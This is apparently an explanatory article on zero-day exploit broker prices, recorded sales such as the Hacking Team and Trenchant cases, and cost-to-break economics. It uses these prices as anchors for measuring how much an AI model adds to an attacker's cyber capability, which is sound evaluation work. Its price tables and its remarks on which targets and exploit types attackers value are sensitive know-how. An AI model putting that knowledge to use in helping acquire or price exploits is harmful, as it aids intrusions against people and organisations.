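# What a Cyber Attacker's Budget Buys: Exploit Prices, Crime Services and Hired Hackers as a Yardstick for AI Capabilities

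## Why put a dollar figure on a cyber attacker?

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to break into other people's computers, and much of it is for sale. Brokers buy unknown software flaws and resell them, mostly to governments. Criminal groups rent out ransomware (programs that scramble a victim's files until the victim pays), and some hackers will break into a chosen target for a fee. AI developers and risk analysts use the prices in these markets as a yardstick for what AI models can do. They want to know whether a model that can write a working exploit gives an attacker anything that money could not already buy.

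### The vocabulary of a break-in

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. For example, a web shop might display each order at an address ending in the order number, without checking who is looking. Anyone could then see a stranger's order by changing the number. An *exploit* is the working code or method that uses the flaw to gain access or control. In this case, it could be a short script that runs through all the numbers and saves every customer's details. The difference matters for prices because turning a flaw that only crashes a program into a reliable exploit can take weeks of skilled work, and sometimes nobody manages it.

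A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, or an exploit for one. If the company that makes the web shop's software doesn't know about the order-number flaw, shop owners have no fix to install. Once the company discloses and patches the flaw, it becomes an *N-day*, which attackers can still use on any system without the patch. A phone that hasn't been updated for six weeks probably has many N-days. A zero-day can become an N-day in an afternoon, so an exploit may lose most of its value while the seller is still negotiating the price.

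Other terms describe what an exploit achieves. *Remote code execution* (RCE) means running the attacker's code on a machine from across a network, as when someone sends a malformed message to a company's mail server and the server runs the program hidden inside it. *Local privilege escalation* (LPE) means gaining more control over a machine the attacker can already access, as when someone with a trainee's limited login on an office computer obtains the administrator's full control. Phones and browsers now isolate their parts from one another, so taking over the whole device usually requires an *exploit chain*, which is several exploits used together. A malicious web page might use one exploit to run code inside the browser, another to escape the browser's isolation and a third to take control of the phone. That attack still needs the owner to open the page. A *zero-click* attack needs no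 action by the victim, so a phone can be taken over just by receiving a message.

### From a test score to a danger

A dangerous-capability assessment tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm. For cyber attacks, the assessors might ask the model to find a flaw in real software or write an exploit for a known one. The result is hard to interpret on its own because its importance depends on who uses the model. Suppose a model writes a working exploit for a flaw in office software that the maker patched last spring. This could give a teenager with no money or training a first way into a company's network, but an intelligence service already has staff who do such work routinely.

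So the assessors need a *threat-actor profile*, a description of an attacker's money, skill, time and aims. The security economists Schechter and Smith (2003) likewise argued in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* that nobody can say how much protection is enough without assumptions about who the adversaries are, what they want and what resources they have. They criticized the threat models of the time for describing adversaries in words, without numbers. They compared a computer system to a fish, whose safety depends on how many people go fishing, what lines and nets they own and what consumers will pay for the catch.

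Money is the easiest part of a profile to put a number on, and it partly stands in for the rest, since an attacker with cash can hire skill and save time. It also gives a common unit. An exploit, a hired hacker and the computing bill for an AI model all have a price in dollars, which makes it possible to set them side by side. The reasoning then runs in four steps:

1. State a budget. Say the attacker has $50,000 and three months.
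2. List what that budget already buys. Each market price used here is a *price anchor*, a reference point for what the attacker can obtain without AI.
3. Test the model on the same kinds of work, and record what it achieves and what the attempts cost, failures included.
4. Compare the two. Whatever the model adds to what the attacker could do without it is its *uplift*.

Suppose $50,000 buys N-day exploits and access to a medium-sized firm, but nothing close to a zero-click chain for a current phone. A model that writes the N-day exploits for $500 saves the attacker money, while one that produces the zero-click chain within the $50,000 lets the attacker reach a new class of target. The second result is more alarming, but the first also does harm because people who have $500 and will never have $50,000 can now get N-day exploits.

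The argument relies most on step two, which assumes that an attacker with $50,000 can get something priced at $50,000. Whether that is true depends heavily on where the price came from.

### Offers, asking prices and sales

| Kind of price | What it is | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | What a broker publicly says it will pay, usually a maximum | The broker may pay much less, or buy nothing at all |
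| Asking price | What a seller demands in a listing | The seller may find no buyer, or may have no working exploit |
| Transaction price | What a buyer is on record as having paid | Few deals leave a record, and those that do may be unusual |

People have mixed these up for as long as they have collected them. In a discussion on the security blog Shostack + Friends (2006), a commenter named Ryan Russell listed the figures he knew. The firm iDefense, which paid finders for flaws and passed the information to its subscribers, had offered $10,000 for a critical flaw in Microsoft software. Spyware distributors had reportedly bought a zero-day in the Internet Explorer browser for around $11,000. Someone calling himself 0x80 claimed on a mailing list to have received $18,000 for a vulnerability. Russell believed he had read that the security specialist Dave Aitel valued a good remote exploit for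 Windows at about $20,000.

None of the four numbers, as Russell gave them, meets the standard of a documented transaction. They are a public offer, a second-hand report, a seller's boast and one man's valuation without a sale, so their agreement to within a factor of two is less reassuring than it looks.

### Schechter's cost to break

The idea of rating a computer system by the price of a way into it owes most to Stuart Schechter, then at Harvard. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, started from a sales problem: customers could not tell a secure product from an insecure one, so software makers earned nothing by investing in security. He wanted a number that customers could understand, and proposed the *cost to break*, "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability" in the system. Cryptographers already thought this way about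 ciphers, adding up what an adversary would have to spend on the cheapest machines and the best methods. A system that nobody can break for less than $1,000, on this view, is strong enough to guard $100 from someone who is after money. (A footnote adds the condition that the attacker cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. More on that below.)

Nobody can look up a product's cost to break, so Schechter proposed using two rewards to set upper and lower bounds on it. For the upper bound, a firm offers a reward for one working exploit against a competitor's product. If a tester supplies it for $100, a criminal could have bought it from the same tester at that price, so the cost to break is at most $100. For the lower bound, the firm offers a standing reward for every flaw in its own product and repairs each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find a flaw for less than the reward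 would have come forward by then, so the cost to break is at least the reward.

Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, illustrates the scheme with an imaginary company. The company offers a reward of $250 and lets it rise until somebody claims it. Testers report four flaws, then none for 32 days, by which time the reward has reached $1,018. (Ozment gives the rate of increase as a dollar a day, but his totals are only correct at a dollar an hour.) When a competitor boasts that nobody has found a flaw in its product, the company buys a flaw in that product for $100 and advertises the difference in price.

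The upper-bound argument is nearly identical to step two of the modern comparison. An assessor who writes that a certain sum already buys a certain exploit is inferring from one sale what other attackers could have obtained.

The footnote about ten thefts turned out to need a paper of its own. A product that thousands of organisations install offers thousands of victims for one exploit, so a thief weighs the cost of the exploit against everything it might bring in. Schechter and Smith worked out what it would be worth to a thief who robs one victim after another. Let *s* be the chance that an attack succeeds, *L* the loot, *c* the chance of conviction, *F* the punishment in dollar terms, and *d* the chance that a single use exposes the exploit and leads to a patch. One theft brings in *sL − cF* on average. With probability *1 − d* the exploit survives, and the thief faces the same prospect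 again. The value *E* of the exploit therefore satisfies

*E = (sL − cF) + (1 − d)E*, which gives *E = (sL − cF) / d*.

Suppose each theft has an even chance of yielding $50,000, a 1% chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $500,000, and a 10% chance of exposing the exploit. Each theft is then worth $20,000 and the exploit $200,000, which is the most a rational thief would pay for it. Doubling the chance of exposure halves the exploit's value, which is why Schechter and Smith urged victims to share what they learn about attacks.

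The formula also helps show whether an AI model adds danger. If the exploit costs $250,000, this thief doesn't attack. If a model lowers the cost to $50,000, the thefts begin, even though the exploit was for sale all along. So the fact that money could already buy an exploit shows only that the attack was possible for somebody willing to pay, not whether a model adds danger.

Schechter and Smith simplified the problem at this stage by assuming that the supply of identical victims is unlimited and that thieves never act at an expected loss. They set adversaries such as terrorists apart for that reason, and a government that spies on dissidents fits no better, since it has no loot to count. Risk also depends on more than cost. *Economics of Software Security*, a research summary by Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues (2005), treated the expected cost of finding a vulnerability as a measure of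 the software's strength, but made the risk of running the software depend also on the number of potential adversaries.

### What the idea assumed about markets

Researchers in these years disagreed about whether a market in vulnerabilities was a good idea. Camp and Wolfram (2000), in *Pricing Security*, likened insecurity to pollution because both harm other people, and proposed a market in vulnerability credits. Schechter doubted that such a currency could work, because the harm a flaw does depends on the machine and the data on it. He thought private rewards would be enough, without government involvement. Ozment liked the rewards but saw ways to cheat. A tester could collect the reward and then sell the same flaw on the black market before the patch was ready. An engineer inside the company could plant flaws and split the proceeds with a tester outside.

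In *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, Kannan and Telang (2005) compared the public's safety when firms like iDefense pay for flaws with its safety under the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which accepted reports without paying for them and warned everyone. They found that an unregulated market almost always does worse. The firm protects its paying subscribers and can then profit by leaking the flaw, since subscriptions are worth more when everybody else is in danger. The result comes from a mathematical model with one flaw, one honest finder, one hacker and a monopoly buyer, not from sales data. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a flaw stays with whoever first paid for it.

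Cost to break rests on a more basic assumption that price reflects cost. Anderson (2020) explains in *Security Engineering* that in a competitive market, the price settles at the marginal cost of production, which is the cost of making one more unit. In 1870, for example, coal sold for nine shillings a ton, which matched the costs of the mines that were only just staying in business. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that markets are efficient, assuming that buyers and sellers have full property rights and complete information, behave rationally, and face negligible costs of doing business.

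Exploits fit these conditions badly. The seller can keep a copy and sell it again. A buyer who examines an exploit closely enough to judge it has more or less received it already. Both sides may want to stay anonymous, which means paying a go-between. Anderson also points out that information costs almost nothing to copy, so open competition drives its price towards zero. If an exploit sells for a large sum, much of its price must therefore come from secrecy. In *Vulnerability markets*, a 2005 talk at a hacker congress, Böhme called the trade "neither structured nor liquid". In such a thin market, two similar exploits can sell for very different prices.

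Schechter assumed that a tester who sells to a company for $100 would sell to a criminal for the same price. This is the assumption that matters most for judging AI models. Some testers would, but Ozment describes security analysts who look for flaws for enjoyment or reputation and report them to the maker for free. Such a person might accept the company's $100 but refuse to sell to a gang at any price. Where sellers choose their customers this way, a criminal can get less for the same money than published prices suggest, and an assessor who relies on those prices will underestimate what a model adds.

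## What do exploit brokers offer for a zero-day?

Exploit brokers keep their sales secret, but since 2015 a few have published lists of what they will pay researchers for each kind of target. These lists are a starting point for pricing a zero-day, though every figure is an offer price.

### The offers in 2026

Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, has the longest current price list. TrendAI, the business arm of the security company Trend Micro, gives Crowdfense's prices as of early 2026 in *Edge Under Siege*, a study of attacks on network equipment. Two rivals, Operation Zero and Advanced Security Solutions, have announced higher prices for phone exploits. SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits* covers Operation Zero, which has since come under US sanctions. Red Hot Cyber's *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced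 Security Solutions* (2025) covers the other firm, which was founded in the Emirates in August 2025. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an anonymous compilation, gives Operation Zero's prices for exploits of the messaging app Telegram.

| Target | Public offer | Broker | Date of offer or survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any smartphone, by text message | up to $20 million | Advanced Security Solutions | August 2025 |
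| iPhone or Android phone, full chain | up to $20 million | Operation Zero | September 2023 |
| iPhone, zero-click chain | $5–7 million | Crowdfense | early 2026 |
| Android phone, zero-click chain | $5 million | Crowdfense | early 2026 |
| Telegram, full chain | up to $4 million | Operation Zero | March 2025 |
| Chrome on a desktop computer, full chain | $1.5 million | Crowdfense | early 2026 |
| Windows, zero-click chain | $1 million | Crowdfense | early 2026 |
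| Word or Excel, RCE | $500,000 | Crowdfense | early 2026 |
| Apache or Microsoft web server, RCE | $500,000 | Crowdfense | early 2026 |
| Microsoft Exchange mail server, RCE | $250,000 | Crowdfense | early 2026 |
| Windows or Linux, LPE | $100,000 | Crowdfense | early 2026 |
| Cisco or Fortinet network device, RCE | $100,000 | Crowdfense | early 2026 |
| Home router, RCE | $50,000 | Crowdfense | early 2026 |

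Crowdfense's phone prices look stable. ForkLog's *The zero-day market*, which covers events up to April 2026, gives the same maximums for iPhones and Android phones.

The $20 million offers are harder to believe. Operation Zero raised its price from $200,000 to $20 million in one announcement, citing "high demand on the market", and said the end user would be a country outside NATO. Its chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, told TechCrunch that his rivals were probably paying more than their outdated price lists showed. According to Cyber Security News, he also said his own new prices might be temporary. 9to5Mac relays another explanation, that the war in Ukraine and the sanctions put researchers off dealing with a Russian firm, so the firm has to offer more. A practitioner called the sum "irrationally high" in CPO Magazine. The anonymous compilation says Operation Zero cut the offer to $2.5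 million in August 2025, but it cites a news article about another broker's launch, so that figure needs confirmation.

Publishing an offer costs nothing. The startup IRIS C2 advertises possible million-dollar payouts for exploits. *Felons, Fraudsters Flog Offensive Cybersecurity Startup* (Krebs on Security, 2026) identified the people running it as two convicted felons whose recent ventures included fake intelligence companies.

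Even a sincere offer is only the price a broker pays sellers. Customers pay whatever the broker charges, and the broker chooses its customers. Zerodium, the American broker that published the first full price list, charged customers at least $500,000 a year for access to its stock, according to *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods* (Paganini, 2015). One vulnerability research firm told the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, that its prices were three to five times those on Zerodium's list, according to a passage quoted in *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (blkstone, 2017). A criminal gang with $7 million therefore can't assume that it could buy an iPhone exploit chain, because the price might be higher or no broker might be willing to sell to it.

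### Ten years of price lists

In 2012, before any broker had published a price list, an iPhone exploit sold for $100,000 to $250,000 and an Android one for $30,000 to $60,000, according to *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022). Zerodium opened in 2015 and began by offering a million dollars for a way to remotely take over a device running the new iOS 9. Fortune (2015) could not say whether this was a real contest or a stunt, and noted that Zerodium reserved the right to make no offer for any reason. Zerodium published its full price list that November.

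| Target | Zerodium, November 2015 | Zerodium, 2019 | Crowdfense, list of 2024, still current in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, full chain | $500,000 | $2 million | $5–7 million |
| Android phone, full chain | $100,000 | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | $80,000 | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| Word or Excel, RCE | $100,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| LPE on a desktop system | $50,000 | not available | $100,000 |

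Crowdfense entered the market with an offer of up to $3 million for phone exploits, which Vice's *Startup Offers $3 Million to Anyone Who Can Hack the iPhone* called the highest public price for such tools. In January 2019 Zerodium raised its offers to $2 million for an iPhone exploit and $1 million for a WhatsApp or iMessage exploit. Check Point's *Graphology of an Exploit* (2020) also records the $1 million offer. That September Zerodium offered more for Android than for the iPhone for the first time. The compilation takes this as a sign that Google had made Android harder to break, though a glut of iPhone exploits would also have pushed the iPhone price below Android's. In 2024 Crowdfense roughly doubled its phone prices. 9to5Mac, following TechCrunch, attributes the increase to Apple and Google securing their products better and patching them faster.

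*Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers* (Dellago, Simpson and Woods, 2022) tracked the maximum prices that brokers published and found that they rose by about 44% a year, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*. At that rate, prices double in less than two years, and a price of $100,000 would reach $3.8 million in ten.

That number depends a lot on which rows of the list it includes, and just as much on the starting prices. Between the 2015 and 2024 lists, the Android price grew by nearly 60% a year, the top iPhone price by about 37%, and the price of a desktop LPE by less than 10%. Paganini gives Zerodium's 2015 iPhone price as $150,000, while the compilation gives $500,000. The higher figure is more plausible, since Zerodium had offered $1 million two months earlier and went to $1.5 million the next year. Starting from $150,000 would raise the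 iPhone price's annual growth rate from about 37% to nearly 60%.

Some of the growth also reflects brokers asking for a more capable exploit, since the 2015 iPhone entry is for a "remote jailbreak" and the later ones specify a zero-click chain. Brokers also revise their lists in jumps, years apart. Crowdfense's phone maximums haven't changed since 2024, so growth over the last two years is zero, unless Zelenyuk is right that brokers quietly pay more than their old lists show. The 44% measures growth in advertised maximums, and actual payments may not have grown at the same rate.

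### What a broker pays for

Crowdfense will pay fifty to seventy times as much for an iPhone chain as for a Windows LPE. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, explain such gaps by saying that buyers pay for a working capability, of which the flaw is only one part. They write the price of any security product as

*P = f(U, S, X, R, A)*,

where *U* is its usefulness to the buyer, *S* its scarcity, *X* its exclusivity and the operational demands on it, *R* the legal and disclosure risk, and *A* the available substitutes. Nobody could calculate a price from this, since they leave the function *f* unspecified. It is still a useful checklist, and production cost isn't on it. Cost limits how many exploits people make, but a buyer with a cheaper way in won't pay more just because the exploit was hard to write.

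The price difference between a phone chain and a desktop LPE comes mostly from the defences each has to get past. The seller of a phone chain needs a flaw for each defence and has to make all the exploits work together. A seller with only part of the chain gets less. In a 2024 announcement quoted by Security Affairs, Crowdfense offered between $10,000 and $9 million per submission and said it would price partial chains proportionally.

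Brokers offer more for exploits that need no action from the victim. For Telegram, Operation Zero offered up to $500,000 for remote code execution that needs one click and up to $1.5 million if it needs none. A careful target may never click, and one who does may become suspicious and hand the message to an expert.

Zerodium required persistence for its $2.5 million Android price, meaning that the attacker's access had to survive a restart of the device. Without persistence, an attacker has to break in again after every restart, and each break-in is another chance to be noticed. Reliability matters for a similar reason, because an exploit that crashes the phone one time in five leaves evidence. Some buyers care about this more than others. *Crash exploit and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) describes US procurement as demanding extremely high accuracy, trust and stealth, which pushes it towards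 expensive exploits. China's decentralized contracting, by her account, gets more out of each exploit by continuing to use it as an N-day.

Zerodium paid its listed prices only for "exclusive, original, and previously unreported vulnerabilities", and the seller could neither resell the exploit nor tell the software's maker. The compilation includes a 2024 forum listing for an exploit against Fortinet's remote-access software at about $30,000, or $60,000 for exclusive rights. These are asking prices, so they show only what one seller thought exclusivity was worth. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* explains why a buyer might pay extra for exclusivity. If other people hold the same exploit, any of them may use it carelessly and get it patched, so each owner has a reason to use it quickly. Paying for exclusivity reduces that risk, but a dishonest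 broker can still sell the exploit twice.

The price also depends on how many people use the target. Crowdfense offers $1.5 million for an exploit chain against desktop Chrome and $300,000 for one against Firefox, which has far fewer users. The two browsers also differ in how hard they are to break, so popularity can't be the whole explanation.

### How long a zero-day lasts

A buyer who pays millions for an exploit wants to know how long it will keep working. The best evidence is *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The collection came from a vulnerability research group that RAND calls BUSBY to keep it anonymous. Some of the group's researchers had worked for nation-states, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, and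 the collection included exploits for Microsoft, Linux, Mozilla, Google and Adobe products. When the data ended in March 2016, the public still didn't know about more than half of the flaws.

Ablon and Bogart counted an exploit as alive until its flaw became public, and found an average life expectancy of 6.9 years from discovery. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the platform reliably predicted which would last, although the sample may have been too small to show a link. Exploits that the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. This matters to anyone using a broker, because a $7 million chain costs about $1 million a year if it lasts 6.9 years, but $5 million a year if it lasts 1.4.

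They also measured how often somebody else found the same flaw and made it public. The share of the stockpile lost this way was about 5.7% over a typical one-year period, under 1% over 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years. The yearly figure is a median over one-year windows that varied widely (the standard deviation was 6.8 percentage points), so it leaves out the effect of the bad years. That is why it seems to conflict with the life expectancy, since a steady loss of 5.7% a year would mean an average life of more than 17 years.

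Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the exploit collection RAND studied is small and may not be typical. It adds that RAND could count a flaw as discovered by others only if it became public. If a foreign intelligence service had secretly found the same flaw, RAND would still have counted the exploit as alive and undiscovered. The data are ten years old, and ForkLog reports that faster updates from Apple and Google have since shortened the working life of phone exploits, though it gives no figures.

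RAND also found that researchers needed a median of 22 days to write a working exploit once they had found an exploitable flaw. They finished almost a third within a week and 71% within a month, though the slowest took 955 days. At an invented rate of $1,500 a day for a skilled developer, 22 days of work would cost $33,000. That excludes the time spent finding the flaw, and a modern phone chain needs several exploits. Even so, Ablon and Bogart concluded that labour accounts for less than half the cost of a zero-day, and that most of the cost comes from the exploit's value and the shortage of supply. They also list the costs of equipment, a test laboratory and keeping an exploit working as the target's software changes. If they are right, making exploits cheaper to write won't reduce prices by the same proportion unless it also ends the shortage.

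### Phones and firewalls

Edge devices sit between an organisation's network and the internet. They include firewalls, routers and the gateways staff use to log in from home, and taking one over can put an attacker directly inside the network. TrendAI thinks brokers pay too little for exploits against these devices. It compares Crowdfense's offers with the prizes at Pwn2Own, a contest where researchers break into fully patched devices for cash. By TrendAI's count, Crowdfense offers 20 to 40 times the contest prize for a phone exploit chain but only 2 to 5 times for a home router exploit. TrendAI concludes that edge exploits are cheap for the access they give, which makes them attractive to governments on a budget.

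TrendAI knows this market first-hand but also has a stake in it. It competes with brokers for flaws through its Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys them from researchers and reports them to the products' makers. ZDI also runs Pwn2Own, so TrendAI sets one of the two prices it compares.

The ratios don't quite match its figures either. The table below divides its offer ranges by its prize ranges. The low end of each result is the lowest offer divided by the highest prize, and the high end is the highest offer divided by the lowest prize.

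| Target | Pwn2Own prize | Crowdfense offer | Offer as a multiple of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, full chain | $150,000–250,000 | $5–7 million | 20 to 47 |
| Desktop browser, full chain (offer for Chrome) | $85,000–200,000 | $1.5 million | 8 to 18 |
| Home router | $3,000–25,000 | $50,000 | 2 to 17 |
| Escape from a VMware virtual machine | $150,000–250,000 | $500,000 | 2 to 3 |
| Windows, LPE | $30,000–90,000 | $100,000 | 1 to 3 |
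| Cisco or Fortinet device | no prize | $100,000 | none |

Broker prices for home router exploits reach 17 times the contest prize, well above TrendAI's multiple of 5. Low multiples also occur outside edge devices. Crowdfense pays only one to three times the contest prize for a Windows local privilege escalation exploit, and phones are the exception. The company firewalls that matter most to the argument have no Pwn2Own prize, so no ratio can be calculated for them.

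TrendAI's case is stronger on how attackers use exploits. It cites campaigns in which attackers used a single edge exploit against hundreds of victims. A $100,000 exploit used against 300 victims costs about $330 per victim, and this kind of repeated theft is what worried Schechter and Smith. But an exploit can be worth far more to the buyer than its price without being mispriced. If many people can find flaws in firewalls, sellers undercut one another however useful the flaws are.

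Cheap substitutes also hold the price down, because attackers don't need to pay $100,000 for a secret flaw in a device whose owners are slow to fix published ones. TrendAI describes a flaw in Ivanti's remote-access gateway that Ivanti patched in February 2025 and an espionage group began exploiting about a month later. By then it was an N-day, so the group could study the patch and look for customers who hadn't installed it.

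Prices can be a misleading measure of danger. Judged by price, an AI model that produces an iPhone exploit chain is at least fifty times as worrying as one that produces a firewall exploit. But a modestly funded group might use the firewall exploit to break into hundreds of companies, while a government may use the iPhone chain against a dozen people.

### What a bug bounty buys

Software makers also pay researchers for flaws, through reward programmes called bug bounties. Apple's maximum was $2 million when Crowdfense was offering up to $7 million for an iPhone chain. Google's record for a single report, as of ForkLog's account, was $605,000, paid in 2022 for five Android flaws that worked together. Zerodium's last price list offered up to $2.5 million for an Android chain at the time. Google paid out more than $17 million in total in 2025, its highest total so far, according to Pesoli and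 colleagues. That would buy two iPhone chains and part of a third at Crowdfense's top price. ZDI's ordinary payments run from $500 to $150,000.

Makers and brokers pay for different things, so the gap in price doesn't mean that the makers are simply outbid. Google wants enough evidence to find the flaw and fix it, after which any exploit for it stops working on updated phones. A broker's customer needs the flaw to stay open and an exploit that works reliably on real people's phones without anyone noticing. *What Is a Bug Worth?*, from the same anonymous site as the price compilation, distinguishes between the defect itself, a proven way of exploiting it, a complete chain and access to a victim's data. A bounty programme can pay for the defect itself, while Crowdfense's top prices are for a complete chain.

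A researcher who reports a flaw to Google also works under different conditions from one who sells to a broker. They can stop once the evidence is convincing, without spending weeks making the exploit reliable. They can usually take public credit, and they know that the flaw won't help anyone spy on a journalist. A broker's price has to make up for the secrecy and the extra labour. A bounty is only what a researcher accepted for helping to fix a flaw. Neither the $100 that Schechter's tester took from a company nor a $605,000 reward is therefore a sound basis for estimating what an attacker would pay.

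## What have buyers actually paid for exploits and spyware?

Few exploit sales leave a public record, and many of those that do ended badly for someone involved. Court records are the best evidence, since prosecutors must be able to prove the sums. Leaked contracts and emails are nearly as good, because their writers were doing business and didn't expect outsiders to read them, but an email may describe a deal that later fell through. Government disclosures show that officials spent the money, but often give one total for several years and products. Press reports are only as reliable as the reporter's sources, and a seller's own account needs the same caution.

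Lists of past prices also contain mistakes. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* counts two deals as sales although the buyer apparently never completed them, and it puts one seller's own account under court-confirmed and government-disclosed sales.

### One Linux flaw at three prices

That seller was Charlie Miller, who had spent five years at the US National Security Agency (NSA). *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) describes his attempts to sell two exploits. In the summer of 2005 he found a flaw that let an attacker break in over a network through a common Linux daemon, a program that runs in the background. He submitted his finding to the NSA for review that November, and a dispute over whether it was classified lasted until the agency approved its release in July 2006.

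Once Miller was free to sell the exploit, a friend with government contacts offered it to several agencies for a 10% cut. One organisation bid $10,000. Miller asked another for $80,000, and it agreed so quickly that he suspected he had asked too little. But this buyer insisted that the exploit work on a particular version of Linux, which it didn't yet do. Miller handed the exploit over for testing and waited more than two weeks without payment, unable to take the secret back. He grew nervous enough to post a hash of it on a public mailing list. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it would let him prove later that he had the exploit first. He eventually agreed to take $50,000 whether or not the exploit worked on that version, and was paid in September 2006.

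Within about six weeks, the same exploit drew a bid of $10,000, a conditional deal at $80,000 and a payment of $50,000. Miller thought he might have missed the fair price by a factor of ten or more.

Miller's other attempted sale failed. In January 2007 an acquaintance found a flaw in PowerPoint, and Miller guessed it might sell for $50,000 to a government or $20,000 to a company. The offers ranged from $5,000 to $12,000. He had settled on $12,000 when he learned that Microsoft had patched the flaw, 24 days after its discovery.

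### What Hacking Team paid

Hacking Team was an Italian company that sold spyware to governments and needed exploits to get it onto people's computers. In *Hacking Team*, Tsyrklevich (2015) examined the company's emails after an intruder leaked them. The company's most productive supplier was Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer who sold exploits for Adobe Flash, a browser plug-in. Hacking Team also bought an exploit for Adobe Reader through the American broker Netragard.

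| Date | Target | Price | What happened to the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | Flash | $45,000 | Adobe patched it in April 2015 |
| January 2014 | Flash | $40,000 | Adobe didn't know of it until the leak |
| Mid-2014 or later | Reader | $80,500, down from $100,000 | Adobe patched it in May 2015 |
| April 2015 | Flash | $39,000 | Adobe patched it within a month |
| May 2015 | Flash | free replacement | Adobe didn't know of it until the leak |

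The replacement came under a two-month warranty. If Hacking Team paid the full $39,000 for the exploit that failed, it got four Flash exploits for $124,000, or $31,000 each.

It also paid in stages. Toropov received $20,000 for the first exploit after a three-day test, then $15,000 and $10,000 over the next two months, provided Adobe hadn't patched the flaw. Netragard's contract had similar terms for anything over $40,000. A price agreed this way is a maximum, and an early patch would have cut Toropov's $45,000 to $20,000.

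These were non-exclusive prices, so Toropov could sell the same exploits to others. He charged about three times as much for exclusive rights. Another broker, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, quoted $105,000 for an exclusive Firefox exploit and $84,000 for a non-exclusive one. Selling exclusively means giving up other sales, so the markup gives a rough idea of how many copies each seller expected to sell, which was about three for Toropov and little more than one for the Firefox exploit. Tsyrklevich also found a Flash exploit in Netragard's catalogue whose description matched one of Toropov's, which suggests that Toropov was selling through more than one channel.

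Hacking Team couldn't buy everything it wanted. Many sellers dealt only with governments. The French firm VUPEN reserved its iPhone exploits for certain customers, and Netragard's founder said an exclusive iPhone exploit could cost over a million dollars. COSEINC, a Singapore firm, asked about $360,000 for an exploit that gained extra privileges from inside Internet Explorer. Hacking Team also appears to have bought a fake Microsoft Office exploit from a seller with doubtful credentials. It struggled to find suppliers it trusted even though it was an established company with government customers, so a lone attacker may have even more trouble.

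Hacking Team partly got around the problem by paying for labour. In 2014 it signed a one-year consulting agreement with Eugene Ching, a researcher in Singapore, for about $60,000. Ching delivered a Windows LPE the following April and received a bonus of about $20,000. Vulnerabilities Brokerage International had asked $150,000 for one, then lowered its price to $95,000. Hiring Ching was cheaper, but Hacking Team had to wait eight months.

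### The San Bernardino iPhone

In 2016 the FBI paid the Australian firm Azimuth Security $900,000 for a way past the passcode on an iPhone 5C used by one of the San Bernardino attackers, according to a 2021 Washington Post report cited in *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*. The exploit only had to work on an old model that the FBI already had in hand. Four months before the payment, Zerodium had listed $500,000 for a chain that could take over an iPhone remotely. The FBI paid more for what looks like an easier job, probably because the terrorism case was urgent.

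Unlocking phones soon became a routine service. By 2018, according to the same compilation, police could buy a GrayKey, a box that unlocks iPhones, for $15,000 with 300 unlocks included, which works out to $50 a phone. The forensics company Cellebrite charged $1,500 for each phone that police sent in. The phones and their software differed, so the drop from $900,000 two years earlier isn't purely a fall in price. Still, the earlier figure was a very poor guide to the price of unlocking an iPhone in 2018.

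### Eight stolen tools

The American defence contractor L3Harris bought Azimuth in 2018 and merged it into a unit called Trenchant, which sells exploits to the US government and its allies. Peter Williams, who became Trenchant's general manager, stole eight of its exploit components and sold them to Operation Zero, the Russian broker with the $20 million phone offer. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026.

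*Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, 2026) reports that the contracts were worth up to $4 million and that the former manager received $1.3 million. The journalist Kim Zetter uses court papers to describe each deal in Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. She notes that the papers describe upfront payments of more than $1.3 million, so he may have collected more.

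Williams used the name John Taylor and signed a separate contract for each tool. The first, in 2022, was for about $240,000. Another, in December 2023, was for $2 million, and one in June 2025 was for $500,000, with $300,000 upfront and two later payments of $100,000. If the total was $4 million, the other five contracts averaged about $250,000. He generally received the first payment once the broker had confirmed that the code worked, and would get more if it kept working. In one deal he also agreed to provide at least three months of support for $10,000 a month.

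### Do brokers pay a small fraction of what they offer?

The Williams case has become the main evidence that advertised prices are higher than what buyers actually pay. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* divides $1.3 million by eight tools to get about $162,000 each, and concludes from the $20 million offer that the advertised maximum was 124 times the real price.

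The calculation uses the $1.3 million Williams had received, whereas an offer states the whole price. His tools averaged about $500,000 by contract value, which alone cuts the ratio to 40. Some of the balance may have gone unpaid more because the FBI stepped in than because the buyer was reluctant to pay. Agents confronted Williams in August 2025, when he had received only the first $300,000 of his latest deal.

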